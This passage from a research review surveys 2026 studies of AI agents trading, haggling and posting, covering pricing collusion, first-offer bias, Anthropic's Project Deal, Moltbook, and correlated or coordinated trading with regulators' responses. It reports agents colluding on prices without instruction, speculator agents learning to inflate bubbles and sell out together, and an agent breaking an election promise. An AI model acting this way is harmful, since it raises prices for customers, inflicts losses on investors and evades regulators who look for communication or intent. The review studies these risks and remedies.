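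Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, also found that penalties reduced collusion more than a written ban did. They ran 90 simulated markets under each set of rules, with pairs of agents dividing up two products. Severe collusion occurred in half the markets without rules and in 5.6% of those where a separate program monitored the results and applied published penalties. A written ban in the agents' prompts made no reliable difference. But Keppo and colleagues found that patient pairs of GPT-5-mini agents dropped their prices almost to cost when told to avoid collusion. The two studies used different markets and wording, so a ban that works in one test may not work elsewhere. Firms that profit from collusion also have little reason to add such a ban.

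### Agents that take the first offer

The pricing experiments use a formula in place of customers. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) instead built a simulated market with agents on both sides. Some agents acted for customers who wanted particular dishes and amenities, such as flautas and outdoor seating, and others acted for restaurants. A second version used building contractors in place of restaurants. A customer's agent searched the listings, messaged businesses, received offers and paid for one. The larger markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

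GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers when they were given the three best matches for each request. When the agents had to search for themselves, the stronger models still did better than picking the cheapest restaurant that served the right dishes.

But every model strongly preferred the first offer it received. Agents accepted it 60% to 100% of the time and almost never took the third, so Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of replying first at 10 to 30 times, though it was 4.5 times in the mildest case. They describe this as speed winning over quality. However, they tested the effect of list order with three identical businesses, and if they tested the order of offers the same way, customers lost nothing when their agents took the first one. The result would then show that agents rarely wait to compare offers, but not how much this hurts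 customers.

The effect of longer search results is better evidence of a loss to customers. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they found. Bansal and colleagues suspect that longer lists led agents to contact more unsuitable businesses, whose offers sometimes arrived first. These results weaken one of the main arguments for shopping agents, that they can consider far more options than a person could.

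The customers' agents all had this bias, which was correlated behaviour rather than a convention. They did not deal with one another or remember earlier purchases, so none of them took the first offer because others did. Since the bias appeared in models from several companies, a market with a wider mix of models would still have it.

The bias toward first offers could become a convention in a market where both sides learn. If restaurants found that only the first reply mattered, they would spend money on replying quickly and put less care into slower, better offers. A customer's agent would then gain little by waiting, so even an agent without the bias would do best to accept the first offer. Bansal and colleagues kept their market static, so this could not happen.

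### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real people and real goods. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees, each with a budget of $100, let Claude interview them for under ten minutes about what they would sell, what they wanted to buy and how they liked to bargain. Their agents then posted listings and haggled for a week on Slack, the company's messaging system, and nobody could step in or approve a deal.

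Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel, but only one was real. In the real market, agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and participants brought in the goods and exchanged them. All agents in the real market and one other ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the remaining two, each person had an even chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model.

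People with Opus agents completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku agents. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. The median price was $12. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

The people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice their disadvantage. Participants rated deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06, on a scale where 4 means fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a difference that chance could explain. With so few people, the survey could have missed a modest preference. The stakes were also low. Losing about $2.50 on each of five or six deals adds up to less than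 $15.

Still, these people saw their results from all four markets side by side, while an ordinary owner sees only the deals that one agent made. A price of $38 for a broken bicycle looks reasonable to someone who doesn't know that another agent would have got $65. Anthropic found the gap by comparing 782 deals across the four markets. A retailer could look for a similar gap by randomly assigning comparable purchases to two models and comparing prices after a few hundred orders, but someone buying a single tent could not.

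Some participants told their agents to bargain hard, but this had no significant effect on what they sold, earned or paid. The choice of model mattered more, but people who cannot see the difference in their results have no reason to switch models or pay for a better one.

Owners are even less likely to object to collusion, because an owner whose agent keeps prices high in step with a rival's agent sees good profits and a stable market. The customers who pay the higher prices do not supervise the agent.

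### Whether agents trade without being told to

In all these experiments, the researchers told the agents to buy, sell or make a profit. In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) tested whether agents would trade if they were able to but had not been told to. They put six agents, running on GPT or DeepSeek models, in a simulated world for 25 days. Each agent began with 38 units of energy, used 3 a day and dropped out at zero. Agents could gain energy by solving computer security puzzles, but there were only three puzzles a day. They could also send messages, hold elections and give one another energy.

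Across 12 such worlds, agents made 86 transfers of energy. Of the 34 that went to an agent about to run out, 32 were large enough to cover its next daily charge. Some agents made loans. When the winner of an election decided who got the puzzles, others traded votes for access to them. One candidate promised a supporter a place, but after winning gave the places to others, and later admitted breaking the promise. In a world with no puzzles to solve, the agents talked and held elections but transferred nothing.

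Zhang and Shang conclude that exchange depends on having productive work, but they ran only one world without puzzles to work on. That world had no transfers, but neither did two of the 12 worlds with puzzles, so it is weak evidence. A stronger comparison involves four worlds where running out of energy had no consequences. Agents made one transfer in those worlds, compared with 41 in matching worlds where it did, though they still competed for the puzzles. What the agents exchanged depended on what they needed, and no one had to assign them the role of buyer or seller.

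The conditions were only partly minimal, because the researchers supplied the elections and the means of transfer, and the models had learned about loans and political favours from human writing. The agents may therefore have been applying human practices to a new setting rather than inventing their own. No new agents joined, so the experiment could not test whether a practice such as lending would outlast the agents that began it.

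### Longer and larger markets

Each run of the pricing experiments lasts at most 1,000 rounds, with the same agents throughout. In a real market, owners rewrite prompts, developers update models and new sellers enter. High prices attract new sellers, and Garra's result with a third seller suggests that adding even one can make a large difference. But new sellers that use copies of the same models might charge the going price.

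The experiments also study the two sides of the market separately. In the experiments by Keppo and colleagues and by Lee, sellers respond to each other but customers follow a formula. In those by Bansal and colleagues, customers' agents make choices but businesses never adapt. Collusion would be easier to sustain if customers' agents took the first offer, because a seller would gain little by cutting its price, and harder if they compared hundreds of offers, because a small cut would bring in many more customers.

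None of the experiments measures human dependence on agents. Project Deal lasted a week, and afterwards its participants could sell a bicycle without an agent as well as before. In the simulations, the shops had no pricing staff for the agents to replace, and nobody switched the agents off to test whether the owners could manage without them.

Lee cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues (2024), which covers a longer period than the experiments but shows less of what the pricing programs were doing. Where two stations were each other's only local competition, profit margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. This fits the idea that collusion requires both competitors to use software. However, the programs were not language models, and researchers could not return the market to an earlier point and change one of them, as Fish and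 colleagues did with their agents' notes.

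## Observations of AI agents interacting in public

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, shows how agents interact outside experiments designed by researchers. Thousands of people set up their own agents to use the site, which works like Reddit. Agents post in topic communities, comment on posts and vote them up or down. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, collected 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from about 185,000 active agents between January and October. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, know of no larger public society made up only of agents.

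Agents on Moltbook mostly talk, and the platform is not a market. It is relevant here because anyone can check whether its large, mixed population settled on shared practices. The busy period was short, with the number of active agents peaking near 124,000 a week and then falling by more than 90%.

The agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps an agent working on its owner's computer. The owner can give the agent a personality and must confirm its Moltbook registration by email and with a post on X. After that, the agent regularly downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and works through it, reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. Anything the agents have in common could therefore come from their models, their owners, Moltbook's checklist or each other.

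### Whether the communities have norms

*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 148,000 agents over the first month and looked for norms in the 189 communities with at least 100 posts. Software grouped posts with similar meanings within each community. A language model then read the ten most typical posts in each group and judged whether they followed a clear norm. It found a clear norm in 406 of the 861 groups, and 130 communities had at least one group with a norm.

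This method measures similarity, which is not enough to show a norm. Copies of one model writing about the same subject would produce similar posts even without reading each other's. Since 86% of agents took part in only one community, a community's style could also be one its agents already had when they joined. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) found that the communities differed little in subject. Only 12 of the 863 communities with enough posts to analyse kept to a topic, and the chess community discussed subjects other than chess.

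Evidence on enforcement comes from a flood of posts in February, when agents began publishing short coded messages to claim units of a digital token. On 9 February they posted 356,389 of these, 96% of that day's posts. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts discussing the flood in communities that had nothing to do with tokens, of which 305 were complaints. Some came from communities that the flood had not reached.

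A rule is a norm if breaking it brings disapproval, so these complaints are some evidence of a norm against spam. But Feng and colleagues counted objections and did not test whether any spammer stopped. Zerhoudi and colleagues saw no enforcement, largely because they looked at votes. Posts received 163 upvotes for every downvote, and 6.7 million comments received a total of 1,084 downvotes. The agents complained about spam but rarely downvoted it, which would have pushed it down the feed.

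The agents' complaints about spam may not have originated on Moltbook. Language models learn from forums where people often complain about spam, so a fresh copy of a model that had never seen the site might object just as readily. Comparing fresh copies with the agents on Moltbook would show whether those agents had learned anything from the community.

### Whether agents change by taking part

Li and colleagues tested more directly whether votes influence what agents post. They compared each batch of an agent's posts, usually ten, with its next batch. If votes mattered, the later posts should have moved towards the agent's most popular earlier posts and away from its least popular ones. When they shuffled the votes at random and repeated the calculation, the results looked almost the same. Agents' later posts also didn't move closer to posts they had commented on than to random posts from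 the same day.

The researchers also posted 45 questions asking agents to name influential accounts or notable posts. Only one question drew valid recommendations, and those did not agree.

Feng and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. After their highest-scoring post, 71% of 9,214 agents wrote posts that were less like their self-descriptions, which the researchers attribute to social reward. But the study had no shuffled comparison, and agents were already drifting away from their self-descriptions during their first week. The token flood could also explain part of the change, since posts of token codes are unlike almost any self-description. Li and colleagues' data end on 8 February, the day before the flood peaked.

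Feng and colleagues also report that agents post more after a big success, but their results show this only for the most popular agents. Less popular agents had published most of their posts before their most successful one.

The comparison with shuffled votes makes the negative finding more convincing, but the finding has a mundane explanation. Until about 1 March, Moltbook's checklist had no step telling agents to look at the responses to their own posts, and an agent that never sees its votes can't learn from them. In the naming game, by contrast, agents adapted to each other because the researchers included each agent's recent interactions in every prompt it received.

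Moltbook therefore shows that a population of agents can be large and busy without developing shared habits, but it does not show that language models are unable to develop them. A shopping agent whose operator records which offers succeeded would be more like the laboratory agents than like those on Moltbook.

### The effect of a shared checklist

Zerhoudi and colleagues traced much of the agents' behaviour to Moltbook's instruction files. They found six changes in archived copies of the files and compared activity before and after each, usually over a week on either side. An early limit on comments had no visible effect. The other five were as follows.

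| Change in the instructions | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 February: check in every 30 minutes instead of every few hours | Share of posts receiving a comment fell from 90% to 32% |
| 8 February: limits on an agent's first day | First-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0 per agent |
| 14 February: no token promotion in the main community | Token posts there fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day |
| 25 February: a puzzle before a post appears, and looser rules on following | Posts rose from 12,176 to 31,629 a day |
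| About 1 March: a new checklist, with a rule against posting just because time has passed | Posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616 a day |

They conclude that agents obey hard limits and explicit steps but ignore general advice, though the figures are less clear. When token posts fell after 14 February, other posts in the main community fell almost as much, so the share of token posts dropped only from 40.5% to 35.7%. The decline in March may partly be the end of the surge that began on 25 February. When upvoting became an explicit step, the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%. There was no comparison group of agents that kept the old instructions.

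The examples in Moltbook's instruction files are more persuasive evidence, though Moltbook may never have intended them as rules. Every example of how to post used the community called "general", and 63% of all posts went there. Excluding the token posts in that community, it still received about 38% of the remainder. This is shared text, one of the three routes to common behaviour, and it suggests that an example in a manual can matter as much as an instruction. If the sample code for a shopping agent opened every negotiation 20% below the listed price, many agents might do the same.

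Other habits, including an agreeable tone and the agents' tendency to describe themselves as AI assistants, persisted through every change to the files. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute these habits to the models' training. On that account, interaction between the agents explains fairly little of their behavior.

### How much of it was human

Some posts that appeared to come from agents were written by people. Li (2026) recounts in *The Moltbook Illusion* that the security firm Wiz traced 1.5 million registered agents to about 17,000 human accounts, an average of 88 per account. A security flaw also let people post as any agent. Zerhoudi and colleagues, by contrast, found 106,916 linked X accounts, almost all with a single agent.

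Both counts could be right, because one person can open many X accounts. Of the linked accounts, 71% had a default picture and no biography, which is consistent with throwaway accounts. Wiz also counted every registration, and most registered agents never posted or commented.

Feng and colleagues treat people as passive observers, and *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* assumes that no humans take part. Both studies therefore count posts that people wrote or prompted as agent behaviour. De Marzo and colleagues accept that they cannot verify the agents' autonomy, but argue that there was too much activity for people to have directed each exchange.

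In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li tries to measure human influence on AI agents from the timing of their posts. An agent following a schedule should post at regular intervals unless a person prompts it. Each agent's score is the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts divided by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4 and 4 hours score 0, and gaps of 1, 1 and 10 hours score just over 1. Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classifies the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1 as human-influenced.

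None of the episodes that made Moltbook famous, including a religion based on crustaceans, began with a clearly autonomous agent. Otherwise, these episodes might have been the most striking examples of an agent culture.

The percentages are doubtful because irregular timing can have causes other than people. Moltbook went offline for 44 hours during the study. An agent that posted every four hours but could not post during the outage could have gaps of 4, 4, 4 and 48 hours, which would give it a score of 1.27 unless the analysis excluded the outage. The switch to 30-minute check-ins would also have disrupted a regular rhythm.

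Zerhoudi and colleagues treated irregular timing as a sign of automation. They found it in 99 of the 100 most active agents still on the site, whose typical gaps between posts were under four minutes. One agent's typical gap was about a hundredth of a second. A script that posts in bursts can look as irregular as a person, so timing alone cannot show whether a person or a script was in control.

### Resemblance to human communities

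De Marzo and colleagues compared Moltbook's statistics with those of human sites. As on Reddit, a few posts attract most of the discussion. Commenting on a post slows as the post ages, at a rate close to the one researchers had found on Twitter. On Reddit, upvotes rise roughly in proportion to comments, but on Moltbook they rise with the number of comments to the power of 0.79, so a post with ten times as many comments gets only about six times as many upvotes.

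The researchers excluded posts that spam bots had flooded, which were under 1% of posts but held about half of all stored comments. Even so, the resemblance is weak evidence of shared conventions. Moltbook copied Reddit's design, and a feed that shows popular posts to everyone will concentrate attention on them whoever is reading. The curves might look much the same if the agents shared no conventions.

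In two incidents in 2026, agents deployed for unrelated tasks formed shared naming and messaging conventions. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) compares this to the way people organise in disasters. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) reproduces many of the patterns in one of the incidents with simple models of copying.

### The standards companies have written

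In commerce, companies have written their own conventions rather than waiting for them to emerge. The main ones cover different parts of a purchase.

| Standard | What it covers | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol | Connecting an agent to tools and data | Anthropic |
| Agent2Agent | Messages between agents | Google |
| Universal Commerce Protocol | Finding out what a shop supports, and checkout | Shopify and Google |
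| Agentic Commerce Protocol | Checkout | OpenAI and Stripe |
| Agent Payments Protocol | Proof that an agent may buy and pay | Google |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Proof of which agent is visiting a shop | Visa, with Cloudflare |

Visa's standard helps shops tell a customer's agent from an unknown bot. The agent signs its requests with a digital key. The shop checks the key against a list of approved agents, so whoever keeps the list has a say in which agents can shop.

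Control over the other standards varies. In 2025 Google handed Agent2Agent to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, and Anthropic moved the Model Context Protocol to a fund there. OpenAI and Stripe published their checkout standard as open source and maintain it themselves. An open licence lets anyone use a standard or publish an altered version, but an altered version is useless until others adopt it. The maintainers of the version most shops use can therefore keep a good deal of power without exclusive rights to it.

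Agents still made little use of protocols in late 2026. By late November, protocols carried about a fifth of the agent orders on Forter's network. If that share held elsewhere and agents placed one order in 6,150, protocols carried about one online order in 30,000. Most purchasing agents relied on much older conventions designed for people, such as the search box and the shopping cart.

### Designed and emergent conventions

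A written standard can still be a convention in Lewis's sense, since a shop uses a message format because it expects agents to use it too. It differs from an emergent convention in how that expectation arose and who can change it. A standard has known authors, a version number and requirements that a developer can look up. Because an emergent convention has none of these, a company may not realise that its agents follow one until something goes wrong.

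The two kinds of convention can also build on each other. The Universal Commerce Protocol does not specify how agents should haggle, so they could develop their own customs about opening offers or how long to hold out while still sending standard messages. Moltbook's token flood also mixed the two. The message format was fixed, and although Moltbook's checklist did not require agents to use it, they did so in hundreds of thousands of posts within a day.

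A regulator who read only the published standards would miss such customs. To find them, the regulator would need records of what agents offered and accepted, preferably from markets using different models.

### Open standards and dependence

Standards also affect how easily people can leave a platform. On a closed platform, one company decides which agents may deal with each other. In 2025, for example, Meta gave businesses on Facebook and Instagram free agents to answer customers, but only users of Meta's platforms could reach those agents. A closed platform can screen out fraud and compensate customers when an agent makes a mistake. It can also charge high fees, because a business that leaves loses access to the customers there.

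An open standard weakens the supplier's hold on its customer. For the camping retailer, moving to a rival's pricing agent would cost $10,000 and returning to human pricing would cost $60,000. If a shared format cut the cost of changing agents to $2,000, the most the supplier could overcharge without losing the retailer would fall from about $1,000 a year to $200. Some cost would remain because a standard for messages does not transfer everything the old agent had learned about the business.

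The $60,000 would not fall and could rise, as Arthur's model of increasing returns shows. Suppose each user of an agent makes it worth 1 more to everyone else, and a shop owner values dealing with people at 50 more than using either of two rival agents. Each agent has 40 users. If the agents use incompatible formats, other users add only 40 to the value of either agent, so the owner stays with people. Under an open standard, all 80 users count, so the owner adopts an agent.

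The standard prevents either supplier from winning just because it took an early lead, but it helps agents in general replace human dealing. Once most shops order through agents, wholesalers have less reason to employ anyone to answer the phone, so going back to human dealing costs more.

Designers can limit this by keeping a human route in the standard. The Universal Commerce Protocol, for example, can hand a purchase over to the buyer, but this only helps if the shop maintains a page where a person can complete it. The warning sign would be shops that take most of their orders through protocols and neglect their web pages and phone lines. This is unlikely while protocols carry one order in tens of thousands.

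## Models and official assessments of correlated trading

Prices in a financial market can crash if enough agents sell at the same moment for the same reason, even if they share no convention and no agent knows that the others exist.

### How a million agents can count as two

Averaging many judgements cancels out errors only if the errors are at least partly independent. Suppose *n* agents are equally error-prone, and any two of their errors have correlation *r*. Their average is then as reliable as the average of this many independent agents:

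*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

This effective number is the value of *m* at which σ²/*m*, the variance of an average of *m* independent errors, equals the variance given by the earlier formula for an average of correlated errors.

With a million agents and *r* = 0.5, the formula gives 1,000,000 ÷ 500,000.5, so the agents count as just under 2 independent ones. If each agent typically misjudges a share's value by $10, the average of a million independent agents would be off by about a cent, but at *r* = 0.5 it is off by about $7. Adding more agents barely helps, because ten already count as 1.8 and the limit is 1/*r*, which here is 2. Even a correlation of 0.01 would make the million agents count as only about 100.

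The effective number measures only how far errors cancel, so a value of two doesn't mean that the market has two camps of traders. The value of *r* can also be high for one kind of decision and low for another.

### How alike different models are

Even models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, when random choice would give 33%. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Coming from the same company raised this agreement by only about two percentage points on the first leaderboard and seven on the second. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after allowing for shared companies.

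Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would probably also agree on wrong answers more often than chance. Kim and colleagues did not compare the models with people, so it is hard to tell how much of the models' agreement comes from similar training.

A second opinion is less useful when models make similar mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and made independent errors, the majority would be right about 98% of the time.

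*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) measured how similarly seven models traded. Each model traded in 64 situations that varied in the gap between a share's price and its fair value, the recent trend, volatility and analysts' opinions. The researchers removed the part of each model's trades that the price gap explained and compared the rest. Averaging over any number of models could remove only about half the variance of a single model, which implies a correlation of about 0.5. More capable models traded more alike, though seven models are thin evidence for a trend. Not all of the correlated trading is error, since buying on good news from an analyst can be sensible.

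Ross and colleagues put language-model traders into a simulated market for one share. As these agents replaced traders who bought and sold at random, the price followed the share's true value more closely. But when every agent read the same false commentary, which claimed that the stated fair value was 25% to 30% too high, adding agents made the price less accurate, and a market of only agents did worse than one of only random traders. This result therefore shows the danger of a shared source of information more than that of a shared model.

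Models can also shift in the same direction but by different amounts. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), all four frontier models became more cautious as stakes rose from $10 to $10 million. At $10 million, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash valued a gamble at roughly 15% below its average payoff, and GPT-5.6 Sol at about 8% below. A firm that tested an agent with small sums could therefore misjudge how it would handle a large fund.

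Not every experiment finds strong similarity among AI agents. In *Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), AI investors decided whether to withdraw money from a fund. Those running on language models differed in their beliefs and coordinated poorly. Q-learning programs coordinated well but withdrew too much when there was a risk of default.

### A model of AI wealth advice

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulated a stock market in which AI agents manage people's savings. Each client's agent goes through the same steps:

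1. It forms a view of 20 large American companies' shares, using market data that all the agents share.
2. When the client talks to it, it moves money towards the shares it favours. Clients talk to their agents more often after large price moves.
3. Every day, it checks whether the portfolio has become too risky.
4. It trades at once, which moves prices and affects the next day's risk check.

Half the agents have a volatility target. If a client's target is 12% a year and measured volatility rises to 24%, the agent halves the client's shareholdings. Three in ten agents also follow a rule that halves shareholdings after a 15% loss. Kohli drew the underlying share returns from 8,312 real trading days between 1990 and 2022. In the main case, Kohli assumed that agents manage 5% of the market.

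#### Where the figure of two comes from

Kohli estimates that agents' views in this market amount to about 2.0 independent decision-makers. The correlation between two agents' views is

*r* = (1 − *h*)(ρ + (1 − ρ)*H*)

where *h* is the share of variation that comes from the client's own circumstances, ρ is the correlation between different companies' models, and *H* is the chance that two clients use the same company. Kohli took ρ = 0.48 from Ross and colleagues and *H* = 0.66 from worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, when one company had 80.5%. With *h* = 0.4, *r* is 0.49, and 1 ÷ 0.49 is about 2.0. Spreading clients over a very large number of companies would raise the result only to 3.5.

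The weakest input is *h*, because Kohli chose its value without a measurement to support it. The same formula gives 1.5 decision-makers at *h* = 0.2 and about 6 at *h* = 0.8. General chatbot use is also only a rough guide to which models manage money.

#### Crowding and market-wide selling

In Kohli's simulations, a market dominated by one model was not more prone to crashes, despite having so few independent views. If every agent prefers company A to company B, they all buy A and sell B. This distorts both prices, but the market as a whole hardly moves. When volatility rises, however, agents with volatility targets sell A and B together. Their selling makes prices more volatile, which can trigger further selling.

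Kohli's main measure is the five-day fall in the share index that agents cause, at a level exceeded only 1% of the time. This fall was 0.6% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.4% when they managed 5%, and 2.2% when they managed 15%. The falls were 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those caused by a traditional automated adviser that had the same views but reviewed each client about once a month. But giving everyone a single model instead of fully independent views did not increase the falls. Kohli concludes that synchronised automation drives market-wide selling and that model concentration drives crowding in single shares.

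The evidence for the claim about crowding is weaker. Replacing the dominant company with ten equal ones reduced crowding by about 1%, which could be due to chance, and by only 5% when agents traded more boldly. Making advice more personal reduced crowding by 10% to 15%.

Concentration increased the effect of an error in one company's model. A false pessimistic signal pushed the index down by 1.05% when it was in the dominant company's model, and by 0.19% when it was in the model of one of ten equal companies.

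#### Remedies

Kohli tested several remedies on identical simulated markets, so differences between them are more reliable than the size of the falls themselves.

| Change | Effect on the agents' worst five-day falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal AI companies instead of one dominant one | about 0% |
| Much more personal advice | +6% |
| Spreading trades over five days | −24% |
| Varying the settings of the risk rules | −52% |
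| Capping the agents' total trading on heavy days | −35% |
| Slower trades, varied settings and the cap together | −63% |

The combined remedy had no measurable cost to clients. It reduced the falls by 59% to 70% under 14 alternative sets of assumptions. Varying the settings worked best when volatility targets caused the selling, and slower trading worked best when rules triggered by losses caused it.

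Using language models from different companies had no effect partly because of how Kohli built the market model. The agents mostly judge shares relative to one another, and they follow the same risk rules whichever company supplies their language model. If language models wrote their own risk rules, copies of the same model might write similar ones, and the choice of language model would then affect the automation too.

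#### The 2020 crash with agents added

Kohli also replayed real crashes with agents added. In 2020 the 20 shares fell 39.7% from peak to trough. Agents managing 10% of the market would have deepened that fall by 8.6 percentage points. With the combined remedy, they would have deepened it by 2.5 points, though that estimate is too uncertain to rule out zero. In the 2008 replay, the agents made the low slightly shallower because they sold early and began buying back before the bottom. In this model, agents are therefore most dangerous in fast crashes.

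The replay assumes that other investors would not change their behaviour, but some might buy when agents pushed prices too low, and others might sell first if they anticipated the agents' selling. The agents follow fixed rules and do not use language models, and the market contains only 20 large companies. The results also depend on how strongly trades move prices. Kohli assumed that the effect grows with the square root of unabsorbed orders, which keeps a wave of selling from growing without limit. When Kohli made the effect proportional to unabsorbed orders and gave every agent a risk rule, the worst falls grew from 3.1% to 10.5% as the agents' share of the market rose from 5% to 20%.

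Correlated trading has occurred in real markets without language models. Before the crash of October 1987, investors had $60 billion to $90 billion in portfolio insurance, which used formulas to sell shares as prices fell. In August 2007, funds that traded by computer and held similar shares sold them at the same time. No comparable data exist yet on trading by AI advisers, so the 63% and the 8.6 points are simulation results, not forecasts.

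### Speculators that plan ahead

*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes Wharton School research on AI speculators that cause crashes for profit, whereas Kohli's agents cause them by accident. The model also includes investors who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall.

Suppose a share is worth $100. Two speculators buy heavily and push the price to $110. Other investors see the rise and push it to $130. The speculators then sell to them, and the price collapses.

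This is harder to sustain than ordinary collusion between sellers. Once the price reaches $130, each speculator wants to sell before the other. And if no bubble forms, the speculators can do little to punish one that didn't cooperate. In simulations, AI speculators trained by trial and error to plan ahead still learned, without communicating, to create bubbles and sell out together. They used rules triggered by past prices, and did the most damage when many other investors were following trends.

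Such coordination differs from herding, in which agents react in the same way to the same signal and often lose money by selling into a fall they are making worse. The planning speculators take account of how the others will trade and profit at other investors' expense. Giving agents different settings for their risk rules would break up a herd, but speculators that profit from coordinating would still have a reason to look for ways to do it.

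Traders that respond to one another and traders that only share a flaw can look alike from outside. In earlier work, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found that simpler AI speculators also earned collusive profits without any agreement. Goldstein (2026), in a presentation to a European Central Bank forum, explained that this happened in two ways. When prices contained little random noise, the programs used price triggers to keep one another in line. When noise was high, a shared flaw in how they learned made them all trade too cautiously. Only the price triggers involve a response to other traders. Goldstein added that regulators detect human collusion by looking for communication or shared intent, which neither case requires.

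*Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) derives a similar result for learning agents and notes that human speculators can also profit from trend-followers. The new finding in the Wharton simulations is that programs can discover the method on their own. Language models could lose money to traders who use it. Kohli cites evidence that their forecasts extrapolate recent returns about three times as strongly as human forecasts do, which would make agents that trade on those forecasts attractive targets.

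### What central banks and regulators have said

In June 2026, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, gave one of the most detailed official assessments in her speech *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). She said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, and that shoppers mainly used agents for recommendations. She also said that agents could herd, amplifying volatility in stressed markets if they respond to the same triggers in similar ways, but she did not report any case of this. Her most immediate worry was cyberattacks.

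The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, on simulations to find out which features of agents cause herding. Breeden also said that existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that having a human approve every action was unlikely to be realistic. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, called this a potential shift, because the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were sufficient. In April, Breeden's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) had rejected a parliamentary committee's criticism that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach.

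Before the Wharton work on planning, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee had also warned that autonomous systems might deliberately create crises to profit from them, according to the OECD's *Potential Market Crisis from Autonomous AI Trading Systems* (2025).

International warnings about AI and financial stability often concern risks other than correlated trading by AI agents. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates financial authorities from major economies. In August 2026, its chair, Andrew Bailey, warned G20 governments that markets were vulnerable to a disorderly fall and that frontier AI posed risks (*FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, 2026). At its November meeting, the FSB focused on debt that companies had taken on to invest in AI, which they might struggle to repay if AI earned less than expected. It made AI a priority for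 2027, according to the Japanese news report *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念 2027年はAI・ステーブルコインを優先* (日本時事新聞, 2026). A fall in AI companies' shares could cause a crisis even if AI agents didn't trade them.

Lai (2026) reported in October, in *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*, that the FSB has also published 12 sound practices for financial institutions that adopt AI. Guidance for individual firms can only partly address correlated trading, because each firm's agent may act sensibly on its own while all of them sell together. Breeden similarly argued that authorities also need to observe and contain the models' behavior across the whole system.

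### Circuit breakers and critical suppliers

A circuit breaker pauses trading when prices fall too far. American stock markets have one that takes effect when the market falls 7% in a day. Breeden suggested considering something similar for AI, including kill switches that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty models caused a collapse.

Kohli's cap would act earlier, because it responds to how much the agents are trading instead of how far prices have fallen. In the version tested, it took effect when the agents' net trading reached 20% of a normal day's volume, and then limited that trading to 10%. Used alone, the cap was active on 15% of days, but with slower trades and varied settings it was needed on fewer than 1%. A regulator would have to add up trades across competing platforms, so Kohli proposes that platforms combine their totals and add random noise to hide individual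 clients. With a million clients, this worked as well as exact figures. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise caused many false alarms.

Such a cap requires platforms to identify which trades come from agents. If people have come to depend on agents, a kill switch could leave many clients unable to manage their own money during a crash. It would also stop agents that were buying.

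Rules for critical suppliers address the failure of a company that many financial firms rely on. The European Central Bank warned of "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers" in *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published in November. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, already lets supervisors directly oversee technology suppliers they designate as critical. Breeden asked whether important financial firms should also have completely separate backup systems, or be able to rebuild their main systems quickly from scratch. Another option was for one institution to take over another's basic services during a disruption, as Ukraine's banks have arranged to do.

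These measures would help most if a supplier went offline or an attacker tampered with its model. They would do less to reduce correlated trading, because a reliable supplier can still give every client the same bad advice. A backup from another company would help with this only to the extent that its model makes different mistakes.

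## Experiments that take AI assistance away from people

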